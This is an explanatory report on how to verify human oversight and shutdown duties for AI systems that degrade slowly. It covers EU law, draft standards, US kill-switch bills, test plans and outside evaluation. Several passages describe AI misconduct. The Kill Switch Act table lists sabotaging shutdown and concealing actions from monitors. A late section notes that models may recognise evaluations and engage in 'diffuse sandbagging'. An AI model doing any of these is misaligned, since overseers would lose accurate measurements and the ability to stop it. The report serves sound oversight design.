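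Article 72 sets no minimum sample, maximum detection delay or harm budget. A plan to check 100 claims a month and a plan to check 550 could both count as systematic, and an auditor who only confirmed that a plan existed would miss the difference. With the strict alarm threshold used earlier, the first plan would take 52 months to detect a rise to 3%, and the second would take between nine and ten months.

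A provider may detect some declines much faster than any of its customers can. Suppose 50 offices use the claims model and each sends the provider 100 checked claims a month. If the error rate rises everywhere, the provider can collect the 5,200 checks it needs in about a month. But if it rises at only one office, the pooled rate goes up by 0.02 percentage points, a change that would take longer to detect than any model stays in use. The provider should therefore monitor both the pooled data and each office separately. The provider also depends on customers to send correct answers.

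#### Later dates and narrower scope

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because technical standards were late and companies had found compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties will now apply to the uses listed in the Act, such as deciding on benefits, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

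A system already in use when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A change in the cases a system handles is not a change in its design, so a private company's model could degrade for years without coming under Article 14 if its design stays the same.

The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. The definition now excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation. The European Union has also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a softer duty to support their learning. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, so this change mainly affects other systems.

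### The draft European standard

Companies will look to technical standards for the details that Article 14 leaves open. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. For oversight, the relevant draft is prEN 18229-3, the third part of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, so its wording may still change.

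The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Continuous monitoring suits an autopilot because the pilot is present and can feel the aircraft roll. Retrospective review suits the claims model better, because a person would learn more from auditing a random sample each month than from watching decisions all day. Alerts could also work, but only if the office generates them by comparing decisions with correct answers. A company that chose continuous monitoring because it sounded the most rigorous could get the weakest protection against a slow decline.

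Two of the draft's clauses, on the reaction timeframe and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, directly affect the time budget. The most important choice for the reaction timeframe is when it starts. If it starts at the alarm, a company could comply by showing that staff stop the claims model within two weeks, even if the alarm comes four years late. If it starts when the fault begins, it would include the detection delay, but the company would then need a trusted reference and an estimate of when the decline began.

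The problem can also arise where real-time intervention is feasible. In the claims office, a supervisor could hold back any payment but has no reason to, whereas in high-speed trading nobody can intervene before an order goes out. A rule that required extra safeguards only where people are too slow to intervene would miss systems whose overseers have plenty of time but see no sign of trouble.

The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness. It also has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving the system to a safe state, so the transition to a safe state can be examined separately from the stop button. Another clause covers when measures can be left to the deployer, and a requirement for trained fallback staff would belong there.

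ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, a voluntary international technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers how to observe a system's state, how to transfer control and at what cost, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify all this. Treating the transfer as a process with a cost is useful for the claims office, where handing over the work takes weeks of hiring and training. But observing a system's state works best when the states differ visibly, such as "running", "degraded" and "stopped". To use this approach for gradual degradation, the office would have to define "running with 2% errors" and "running with 3% errors" as different states and measure which one the model is in.

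### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill about very large AI systems, whereas the EU rules cover many ordinary ones. The version its sponsor posted, dated 13 July 2026, covers systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year.

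The bill would almost certainly not cover the claims model itself, but it could cover a large language model that many insurers rent to read claims.

#### Required capabilities

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) adds the ability to throttle a system. The bill itself only requires the department to consider throttling when it writes the rules, along with other milder measures such as disabling one capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version.

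The final rules could therefore leave out the measures that best suit a slow decline when the evidence is still weak. The department would also have to consider whether intervening could disrupt critical infrastructure.

#### What would trigger an order

The department could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill defines four kinds.

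| Covered incident | Would a slow rise in errors qualify? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | No |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Possibly, if officials can add up many small harms |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Not if the errors are honest mistakes |
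| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Only on a broad reading of "goal" |

The damage threshold could in principle apply to a slow decline. Suppose 1,000 claims offices each process 10,000 claims a month with the same model, its error rate rises from 2% to 3% at all of them, and each extra error costs $500. The 100,000 extra errors a month would cause $50 million in damage, reaching the threshold after two months. A single office would take about 167 years to reach it. But the bill does not specify whether thousands of separate mistakes count as one incident, and each office would see only its own $50,000 in damage a month.

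Deaths would be even harder to count. If a medical AI system's decline raised a patient's risk of dying by one in a million per consultation, 10 million consultations would lead to about 10 extra deaths. Nobody could tell which deaths were the extra ones, because most of those patients' records would look like any other patient's. Proof would have to be statistical, and the bill doesn't state whether that is enough.

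Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. A company would soon notice an attack or a refused shutdown, but it may never notice a slow decline, in which case the 15-day period would not start. A company that measures less is less likely to notice a decline.

The fourth trigger is the most open to interpretation. A claims model that misreads a new form is not pursuing a goal in any ordinary sense. The GPT-4o update is a harder case, because one could describe a model that flatters users to win approval as pursuing an unintended goal. The definition also mentions a system that behaves contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context". If officials applied that every time an AI system failed to refer a patient as instructed, slow declines would count, but so would many isolated mistakes. A narrow reading is more workable and would exclude most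 gradual degradation.

Under the bill, the government can issue an emergency order only after an incident has occurred. Anadolu Agency notes that even the OpenAI test in July that prompted the bill might not have qualified, because it took place during an evaluation. A credible risk of catastrophe matters for the milder measures that the department must consider including in its rules. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, describes it more broadly, as allowing the government to act when a system poses such a risk.

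#### Orders, audits and penalties

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company carries out the order, and the department gets no shutdown switch of its own. As soon as practicable, the company must also preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance through audits, operating data, inspections or other forensic work.

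A company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but must comply in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Penalties reach $2 million a day for violating the law in general and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders.

This is strong evidence that a stop worked in an emergency, but it comes only afterward. The bill requires companies to maintain the capability but does not schedule a proof test of it. The department could investigate, issue subpoenas or include tests in its rules, and it must publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. The penalties give companies only a weak reason to test on their own, because a company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law, and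 the 30 days do not start if the company never looks for defects.

The duty to preserve data has a similar gap because it begins with the order. If a model has been declining for a year and the company deletes its records after a month, the order will preserve only the last month of records.

#### Where the bills stand

The US House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

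Two other proposals would create related duties:

- Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to write standards for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and revoking their access. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) announced it on 9 September. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The monitoring would look for agents that exceed their approved limits, whereas an agent that degrades gradually may stay within its limits and simply be wrong more often.
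- The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, would require advanced AI models to have a kill switch that the developer controls. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

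### Objections to a legal kill switch

#### Who decides, and what stops

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers' proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act reply that authority is less clear without it. They point to the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which the Commerce Department had to use an export law. On paper, their bill answers the three questions: the Secretary of Homeland Security decides, the order specifies the action, and a covered incident justifies it. The bill requires the choice between throttling a system and shutting it down to be proportionate, but it doesn't otherwise say how officials would choose.

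According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), before issuing an order, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to verify the result. When a system degrades slowly, they may not be able to identify the source. If errors are rising because clinics have changed their forms, the cause is outside the model, and shutting the model down would stop the errors without fixing that cause. Verification would also take a long time, because confirming that an error rate has fallen from 3% back to 2% requires checking thousands of claims.

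Paul objected to the scope of Kennedy's bill, warning that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in Lieu's bill largely avoid this problem, but they also exclude most specialised systems that make decisions about claims, loans or patients. A slow decline in one of those systems could do a great deal of harm without the system ever behaving like a rogue AI.

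#### False assurance

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's requirement and stop there instead of competing to be safer. He also doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough in an emergency, and fears that officials could abuse a power to switch off a communications technology. A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly over similar concerns.

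Supporters of the bill answer that there is currently no baseline. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the requirement to brakes, which allow cars to go fast, and predicts that developers with good controls will win more customers. The sponsors add that incident reports and preserved records would help people learn from failures. In ITPro, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security takes a middle position, saying that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself but would set an emergency baseline.

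Thierer offers no evidence that safety mandates have made AI companies do less. The article's main example, America's slow approval of commercial drones, shows that strict rules can cause delay, which is a different problem from weak rules giving false comfort. But the worry about false comfort is well founded for gradual degradation. A company could pass every audit under the bill and have a stop that works perfectly, while nobody measures whether its model's answers are getting worse. A customer who knows that the model has a certified kill switch might reasonably but wrongly assume that someone is watching for a reason to use it. This is a reason to require companies to measure performance in addition to having a stop.

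The objection that officials could abuse this power has less force here, because they are unlikely to use a rise of one percentage point as a pretext. They are more likely to fail to act when they should. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro that suddenly losing a model could disrupt many businesses overnight. Officials with only statistical evidence of a decline would probably hesitate to risk that.

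### Two narrower duties

#### Montana's critical infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits how far the state can restrict people's use of computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure that AI controls. The bill as introduced would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test their fallback plans. The enacted version instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

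Under the enacted text, the duty arises from deploying the AI, so a rise in errors triggers nothing. An operator would naturally show compliance with a written policy. That policy could still help with a slow decline if it followed NIST's framework, which recommends assigning responsibility for deactivating systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use. But the operator only has to consider that guidance, and a regulator cannot tell from the policy whether staff can run the plant by hand.

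#### Algorithmic trading in the EU

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have both an emergency stop and a regular review. The stop, called a "kill functionality", must let a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client responsible for each order, so it can stop one source of trouble without stopping everything. Its monitoring system must raise alerts within 5 seconds of a relevant event.

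These rules suit a runaway algorithm, which can lose large sums in minutes but sends an obvious flood of orders. They do less about a slow decline. Suppose a firm trades €1 billion a day and its algorithm gradually slips to getting prices 0.01% worse. The firm or its clients then lose €100,000 a day, or €25 million over 250 trading days, though no single order looks wrong. The kill function would not recover these losses, because it cancels only unexecuted orders.

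The yearly review is more relevant because it is due even if no alert has gone off. Each year, a firm must assess and validate its trading systems, algorithms and controls, and test whether the systems can cope with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. The risk management staff write a report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. Trading firms can also compare the prices they obtained with market prices, which are a good trusted reference.

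A similar review of the claims model would need about 2,600 claims, checked by staff who had not seen the model's decisions. Yearly reviews could also miss a serious rise in errors for too long. If the error rate rose to 3% just after one review, the model would make 1,200 excess errors before the next, more than the harm budget of 1,000 in the earlier example.

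## Ways to verify the duty without a fast signal

If a system is reviewed yearly, the company relies on each result for twelve months. Five methods can shorten that period or limit what can go wrong during it. None covers every step from fault to safe state, so a company would usually need several.

### Permission that lapses without fresh evidence

An AI system normally keeps running until somebody decides to take over or shut it down. A regulator or a company can reverse this by granting permission to operate for a fixed period and renewing it only if someone supplies new evidence that the system is sound. Without that evidence, the system stops when the period ends, even if nobody has noticed a decline.

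The evidence for renewal is a set of recently checked decisions. Suppose the claims office must show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below 3%. It needs about 2,600 checked claims for each renewal. A sample of that size will pass a model whose error rate is still 2%, and fail one whose rate is 3%, about 19 times in 20. At 550 checks a month, the office needs nearly five months to collect the sample, so the permission has to last that long.

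A pass proves only that the average error rate over the period was acceptable. If the rate rises to 3% halfway through, the model may well pass because the earlier months bring down the average. It would probably fail the next renewal, after about seven months and 700 excess errors.

The expiry has to be technical, such as an expiring login to the payment system, because the model would keep paying claims if only a letter from the regulator expired. The method fails if managers can extend the login without evidence, and they will be tempted to, because a lapse sends the whole workload to the fallback. At this setting the office would also stop a sound model about once in eight years. Halving the model's volume when evidence is late, and stopping it only later, would reduce both problems.

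Safeguards need fresh evidence as well. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's disclosures, Anthropic revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap and revised a past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. If permission to run the models had depended on the classifier blocking new test requests every week, Anthropic could have found the gap within days, as long as some of those requests took the affected route.

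### The UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations' new rules for automated driving systems also rely on evidence that keeps arriving after approval. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in June 2026 as UN Regulation No. 185 and a companion Global Technical Regulation. Together, the two accommodate countries that certify vehicles in different ways.

Manufacturers still have to run simulations, track tests and road tests, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. But a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on three other things, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026):

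- **A safety case.** This is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, calls it the rules' centre of gravity.
- **An audited safety management system.** UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that this has to cover the driving system's full life cycle. Auditors examine how the company finds and handles hazards, as well as the car itself.
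- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** Manufacturers must monitor their systems on the road, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use what they learn to update their list of hazards.

This approach suits slow faults better than the earlier lane-keeping regulation, whose road test can be as short as 16 hours. Unlike a pass/fail test at approval, a safety case can include a claim about detection, such as "we will detect a rise in errors from 2% to 3% within seven days". An auditor can ask for the calculation behind the claim, and later monitoring data can prove it wrong.

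GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a promising proposal for the guidance that accompanies the rules, under which authorities would judge degradations by their frequency and severity. A rise in minor errors could then count as an unreasonable risk even if no single error was alarming.

The reporting duty depends on occurrences, and a slow decline may produce none that crosses a reporting threshold. The European Commission proposed in October 2026 to add leading indicators, which track precursors such as near misses instead of crashes. Precursors are more common than crashes, so a decline in safety should show up in them sooner. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is encouraging, but distinguishing a crash from normal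 driving is easier than detecting that a fleet is slowly getting worse.

The Commission also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet, and an explicit link between monitoring findings and a review of the approval. That link would bring the rules closer to a permission that lapses. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, so an authority may have to enforce a requirement without a stated way to check compliance.

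### A reference that stays independent

A safety case about error rates needs trusted right answers to compare against. To keep a supply of them, the claims office can continue its blind audit, in which staff decide a held-back random sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendations, and count how often the decisions and recommendations differ. A computer should draw the sample before anyone has seen the claims, because staff under pressure will otherwise pick the easy ones.

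A steady rate of disagreement shows that the model and the staff have not diverged, but not that either is right. Human mistakes also make a decline in the model's accuracy harder to detect. Suppose staff get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of the model. They disagree with the model on 6.8% of claims when its error rate is 2%, and on 7.7% when it is 3%. With the strict alarm threshold used earlier, detecting this change takes about 18,700 checks, compared with 5,200 if staff made no mistakes.

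The office can recover most of that loss by asking a senior colleague to settle each disagreement without knowing which decision was the model's. This adds only about seven reviews for every 100 checks.

To find out whether a rise in disagreements comes from the model or the staff, the office can mix in old claims whose correct answers a panel has already settled. If staff still get 95% of these right, it is more likely that the model has become worse or that the new claims are different. With 500 old claims, the standard error of that score is about 1 percentage point. The office has to replace the old claims when payment rules change or when staff begin to remember them.

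The method is most likely to fail through neglect. In a busy month, the sample looks like duplicated work, and a manager who cuts it will see a shorter queue right away and no immediate harm.

### Slow faults in a copy of the system

With a trusted reference in place, a tester can measure how slow a decline must be to escape detection. The tester feeds a year of stored claims, with the model's decisions and the checked answers, into a copy of the monitoring system. Starting on a secret date, the tester changes a gradually growing share of the correct decisions to wrong ones. Alternatively, the tester can run a faulty copy of the model alongside the real one on live claims, with nobody acting on the copy's outputs.

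A takeover test lacks a starting time when degradation is gradual. If testers introduce the fault themselves, they know when it began and can measure the delay before the alarm and count the excess errors during that delay. Some runs should contain no fault, so that testers can also measure false alarms.

The table shows the expected results of the claims office's earlier plan, with 550 checks a month, two weeks to stop the model after an alarm, and a harm budget of 1,000 excess errors. The figures come from the delay formula for a growing decline and assume a monitor tuned to each rate of growth.

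| Rise in error rate per month | Months until the alarm | Error rate at the alarm | Excess errors before the stop | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3 | 5.2% | 690 | Yes |
| 0.5 points | 5 | 4.5% | 760 | Yes |
| 0.2 points | 9 | 3.8% | 910 | Yes |
| 0.1 points | 14 | 3.4% | 1,080 | No |
| 0.05 points | 22 | 3.1% | 1,300 | No |
| 0.02 points | 41 | 2.8% | 1,700 | No |

The slowest decline this plan catches within the budget is about 0.14 points a month. If the office replaces the model after five years, a decline of 0.005 points a month causes only 900 excess errors even if nobody detects it. The plan therefore fails for steady declines roughly between those two rates. The office can narrow that range by checking more claims or replacing the model sooner.

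The tester should also include sudden faults. A jump to a 20% error rate would cause about 1,030 excess errors in all, about 900 of them in the two weeks between the alarm and the stop.

A real monitor will do worse than the table at some speeds. For example, a CUSUM chart set to catch a rise to 3% subtracts more than it adds, on average, until the error rate passes about 2.5%. A decline that levelled off at an error rate of 2.4% could go unnoticed for years, but a replay would reveal this weakness in an afternoon. Replays are also much faster than seeding trends to test whether people notice them. A computer can replay 29 declines in a day, although runs that reuse the same claims are not fully independent.

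A pass proves that the monitor and the data feeding it would catch a fault of that shape and speed, but it proves little about faults nobody thought to inject. For example, if the tester spreads errors evenly over all claims, the result will not show whether the monitor would catch a decline limited to claims from rural clinics. The replay also ends at the alarm, before anyone has to act on it.

### Unannounced exercises

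An unannounced exercise tests how the organisation responds to the first sign of a decline. A small control group plants that sign, such as an audit report showing an error rate of 3%, and tells nobody else. It then times how long the organisation takes to recognise the problem, decide what to do, stop the model and get staff processing the claims at the required pace.

Suppose the analyst opens the report after a day and spends two more days asking for data. The manager who can stop the model is away for another three days, after which engineers stop it in an hour. A test of the stop alone would measure only the last hour of this six-day response.

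The exercise has to end with a working fallback, so real claims will reach staff. To protect patients, the control group can limit the live part to a tenth of the claims and calculate whether the team could handle the rest. It has to withdraw the false report afterwards so that nobody treats it as genuine data.

Timing matters too, because an exercise on a quiet day with the most experienced manager present is little evidence of how staff would cope in August, when that manager may be on holiday. Under the European Commission's proposed guidance for the UN driving rules, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should likewise test on people who resemble the system's actual users, not only on engineers.

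Passing an exercise shows that one team completed the response once, after being given a warning sign. An office that holds four exercises a year and passes all eight in two years has shown, with 95% confidence, only that it succeeds at least 69% of the time. Exercises are therefore better for finding broken steps than for estimating reliability. Holding them much more often would make the estimate more precise, but staff might start to assume that every alarm is an exercise.

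### When oversight is slower than the system

A list of component failures would miss the manager's absence in that example, because no component is at fault. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for problems of this kind in a generic AI company whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They define loss of control as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes reliably and in time to prevent serious harm. They rejected fault trees, a standard engineering method, partly because these assume a clearly identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

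The researchers reconstructed the company's controls from public documents and applied three methods from systems safety:

- **STECA** examines a description of how an organisation intends to control a system and looks for missing parts. In the published frameworks of AI developers, it found a named role with authority to expand a model's use, but none with authority to reduce it.
- **STPA** takes each command that a person or system can give and asks how it could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. In one scenario, the safety team shuts down an AI agent after it has already produced harmful outputs, because the warning was delayed or the decision procedure was slow.
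- **FRAM** asks how ordinary variation could add up to harm without anything failing. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken control at the same time.

Carlucci and colleagues use the STPA analysis to derive a constraint similar to the time budget. It requires detection and intervention to be faster than the system's safety-relevant actions. If they aren't, the company must slow the system down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. Under another constraint, a company that loses the ability to shut the system down must restore that ability before letting the system continue safety-relevant work.

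The speed constraint is hard to apply to the claims model because the harm doesn't come from any single decision. The model decides a claim in a second and no audit is that fast, so a literal reading would require a person to check every claim before payment. For gradual degradation, a more useful version would compare the time needed for detection and intervention with the time the system takes to use up its harm budget.

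Carlucci and colleagues looked for possible hazards and have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. They had no operational data, other analysts might draw the system differently, and their use of FRAM assumes that the AI agent is not deliberately evading the controls. They recommend that regulators collect measurements that would show whether controls are weakening, such as the time from alert to intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. Companies would publish aggregate figures and give an auditor the full data in confidence.

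### Limits that work without detection

Slowing a system down also limits harm from problems nobody has detected. If the office caps the claims model at 100,000 decisions between yearly reviews, instead of the usual 120,000, an unnoticed rise in the error rate to 3% causes 1,000 excess errors, which is within the budget.

That cap depends on a guess about how bad an undetected decline could get. For a rise of 5 points, the cap would have to be 20,000. A limit on the cumulative effect does not depend on that guess. If the model can pay out no more than $500,000 before a person checks a payment, wrong payments cannot total more than $500,000 between checks. But the harm to patients who wait for treatment is harder to count than money.

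To test a limit on how many decisions a model can make alone, an engineer sets the counter just below the limit in a copy of the system and confirms that the first decision over it goes to a person. The counter has to be outside the model, so that a fault in the model can't affect it. A pass then proves that the limit holds even if the model's judgement fails. The limit does not cap the harm from any one decision, which matters if a single mistake could kill someone.

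People can weaken a limit without exceeding it. A manager may raise it at the end of a busy month, or the company may run five copies of the model, each with its own counter. The tester should add up the volume across all copies and check who changed the limit and when.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a larger insurer's model makes 10,000 decisions a day. The insurer accepts at most 1,000 excess errors if the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, and needs three days after an alarm to decide and stop the model.

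1. At 3%, the model makes 100 excess errors a day, so the harm budget lasts ten days.
2. Deciding and stopping take three days, which leaves seven for detection. The model makes 70,000 decisions in that time.
3. The delay formula gives about 5,200 checked decisions before the alarm, so the insurer must check about 7.4% of decisions, or 743 a day.
4. A reviewer who checks 50 decisions a day can do only a small part of this, so the insurer needs 15 reviewers.

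The 5,200 is an average, and a plan based on it would be late in roughly a third of cases. To be on time in 95% of cases with the same strict threshold, the insurer would have to check about 12% of decisions. It could instead use simulation to set a threshold that gives one false alarm per 100,000 checks. Checking just under 6% of decisions would then be enough, by a standard approximation, with about two false alarms a year. Checking 7.4% leaves a reasonable margin with that threshold.

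The insurer can test each part of the plan. Replays of a sudden rise in the error rate to 3% should produce an alarm within seven days. Replays of smaller and slower rises will show what the plan misses. With the strict threshold, for example, a rise to 2.5% would cause about 1,460 excess errors before the stop. An exercise should confirm that the insurer can decide and stop the system within three days. If that takes six days, only four remain for detection, and the insurer has to check 13% of decisions.

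#### When correct answers arrive late

The plan assumes that reviewers can establish the right answer on the same day. If correct answers arrive only after 30 days, the model makes 3,000 excess errors before the insurer can identify any of them. That is three times the budget, and extra checking cannot reduce it, so the insurer cannot meet the duty at this volume.

It can still meet the duty at a lower volume. The table uses the strict threshold and includes the three days for deciding and stopping.

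| Correct answers arrive | Share of decisions checked | Highest daily volume within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | 7.4% | 10,000 |
| After 30 days | 7.4% | 900 |
| After 30 days | 100% | 2,900 |
| After 90 days | 100% | 1,000 |

If the insurer can't get faster answers and the model is not worth running at 2,900 decisions a day, a regulator that takes the budget seriously should not allow the model to be used. The insurer could argue for a larger budget instead, but it would then have to openly defend the number of wrong decisions it is willing to accept.

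### What the checks cost

Replacing the insurer's model would take 200 people making 50 decisions a day each, so 15 reviewers are a significant but bearable cost. Smaller users have a harder problem. A company whose model makes 1,000 decisions a day, with a proportionate budget of 100 excess errors, also has seven days to detect the degradation. The model makes only 7,000 decisions in that time, and the company would have to check 74% of them, which would remove most of the benefit of automation.

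Small users could pool their checked cases through the provider, though pooling hides a decline at a single company. They could also accept a larger budget of excess errors relative to their volume. At 1,000 decisions a day, a budget of 1,000 excess errors lasts 100 days, and checking about 5.4% of decisions is enough. But if every small user does this, the total harm can become very large.

### Gaming a scheduled test

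A company that knows the date of a test can prepare for it without breaking any rule. It can put its best reviewers on duty, postpone software updates and clear the backlog the week before. The test results then reflect that preparation and can miss a slow decline in normal operation.

Random dates make this harder, as does letting the tester draw cases from the complete log instead of from a sample the company prepared. A tester can also compare the test period with ordinary weeks. If reviewers spent four minutes on each case during the test and one minute the month before, the result does not describe their normal work. The draft guidance for the UN driving rules lets assessors choose test scenarios with the manufacturer's safety claims in mind, including scenarios outside the conditions the system is designed for.

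An AI model might also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. The report also treats deliberate underperformance spread thinly over many tasks, or "diffuse sandbagging", as a separate threat. Running parallel copies on ordinary live cases gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than a special set of questions would.

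### Who should run the tests

The company has the data and the staff, so it has to do the daily checking. But any shutdown costs it money, which gives it a reason to choose easy tests. An outside evaluator has less reason to choose easy tests, but it needs enough access and must be able to report what it finds.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently found this difficult. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

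The same doubt applies to any monitor that has not raised an alarm. A finding of low risk is informative only if a higher risk would have produced a different finding. For a claims model, an evaluator can check this by introducing declines in performance and seeing which ones trigger an alarm. This is much harder for catastrophic risk, because nobody can safely create a realistic example at full scale.

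Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for a separate study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from that study most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

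Access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When capabilities or errors rise gradually, two competent observers can look at much the same data and disagree about whether a limit has been passed, so a company should not be the only judge of whether its models have crossed its own threshold.

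Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself discloses such social ties. However, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's published disagreements show that it is willing to contradict a company. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that needs a company's invitation can lose its access after an unwelcome finding.

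For an ordinary claims model, several parties can divide the work. The company checks its daily sample, and the provider builds the copy for replays. An outside evaluator chooses the exercise dates and the injected faults, and a regulator or a contract guarantees the evaluator's access and right to report the results. The evaluator can recheck a sample of the decisions reviewers passed instead of repeating all 743 daily checks. If 2% of decisions were wrong and reviewers missed half of those errors, about 1% of the decisions they passed would be wrong. An evaluator who rechecked 300 of those passed decisions would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missed error.
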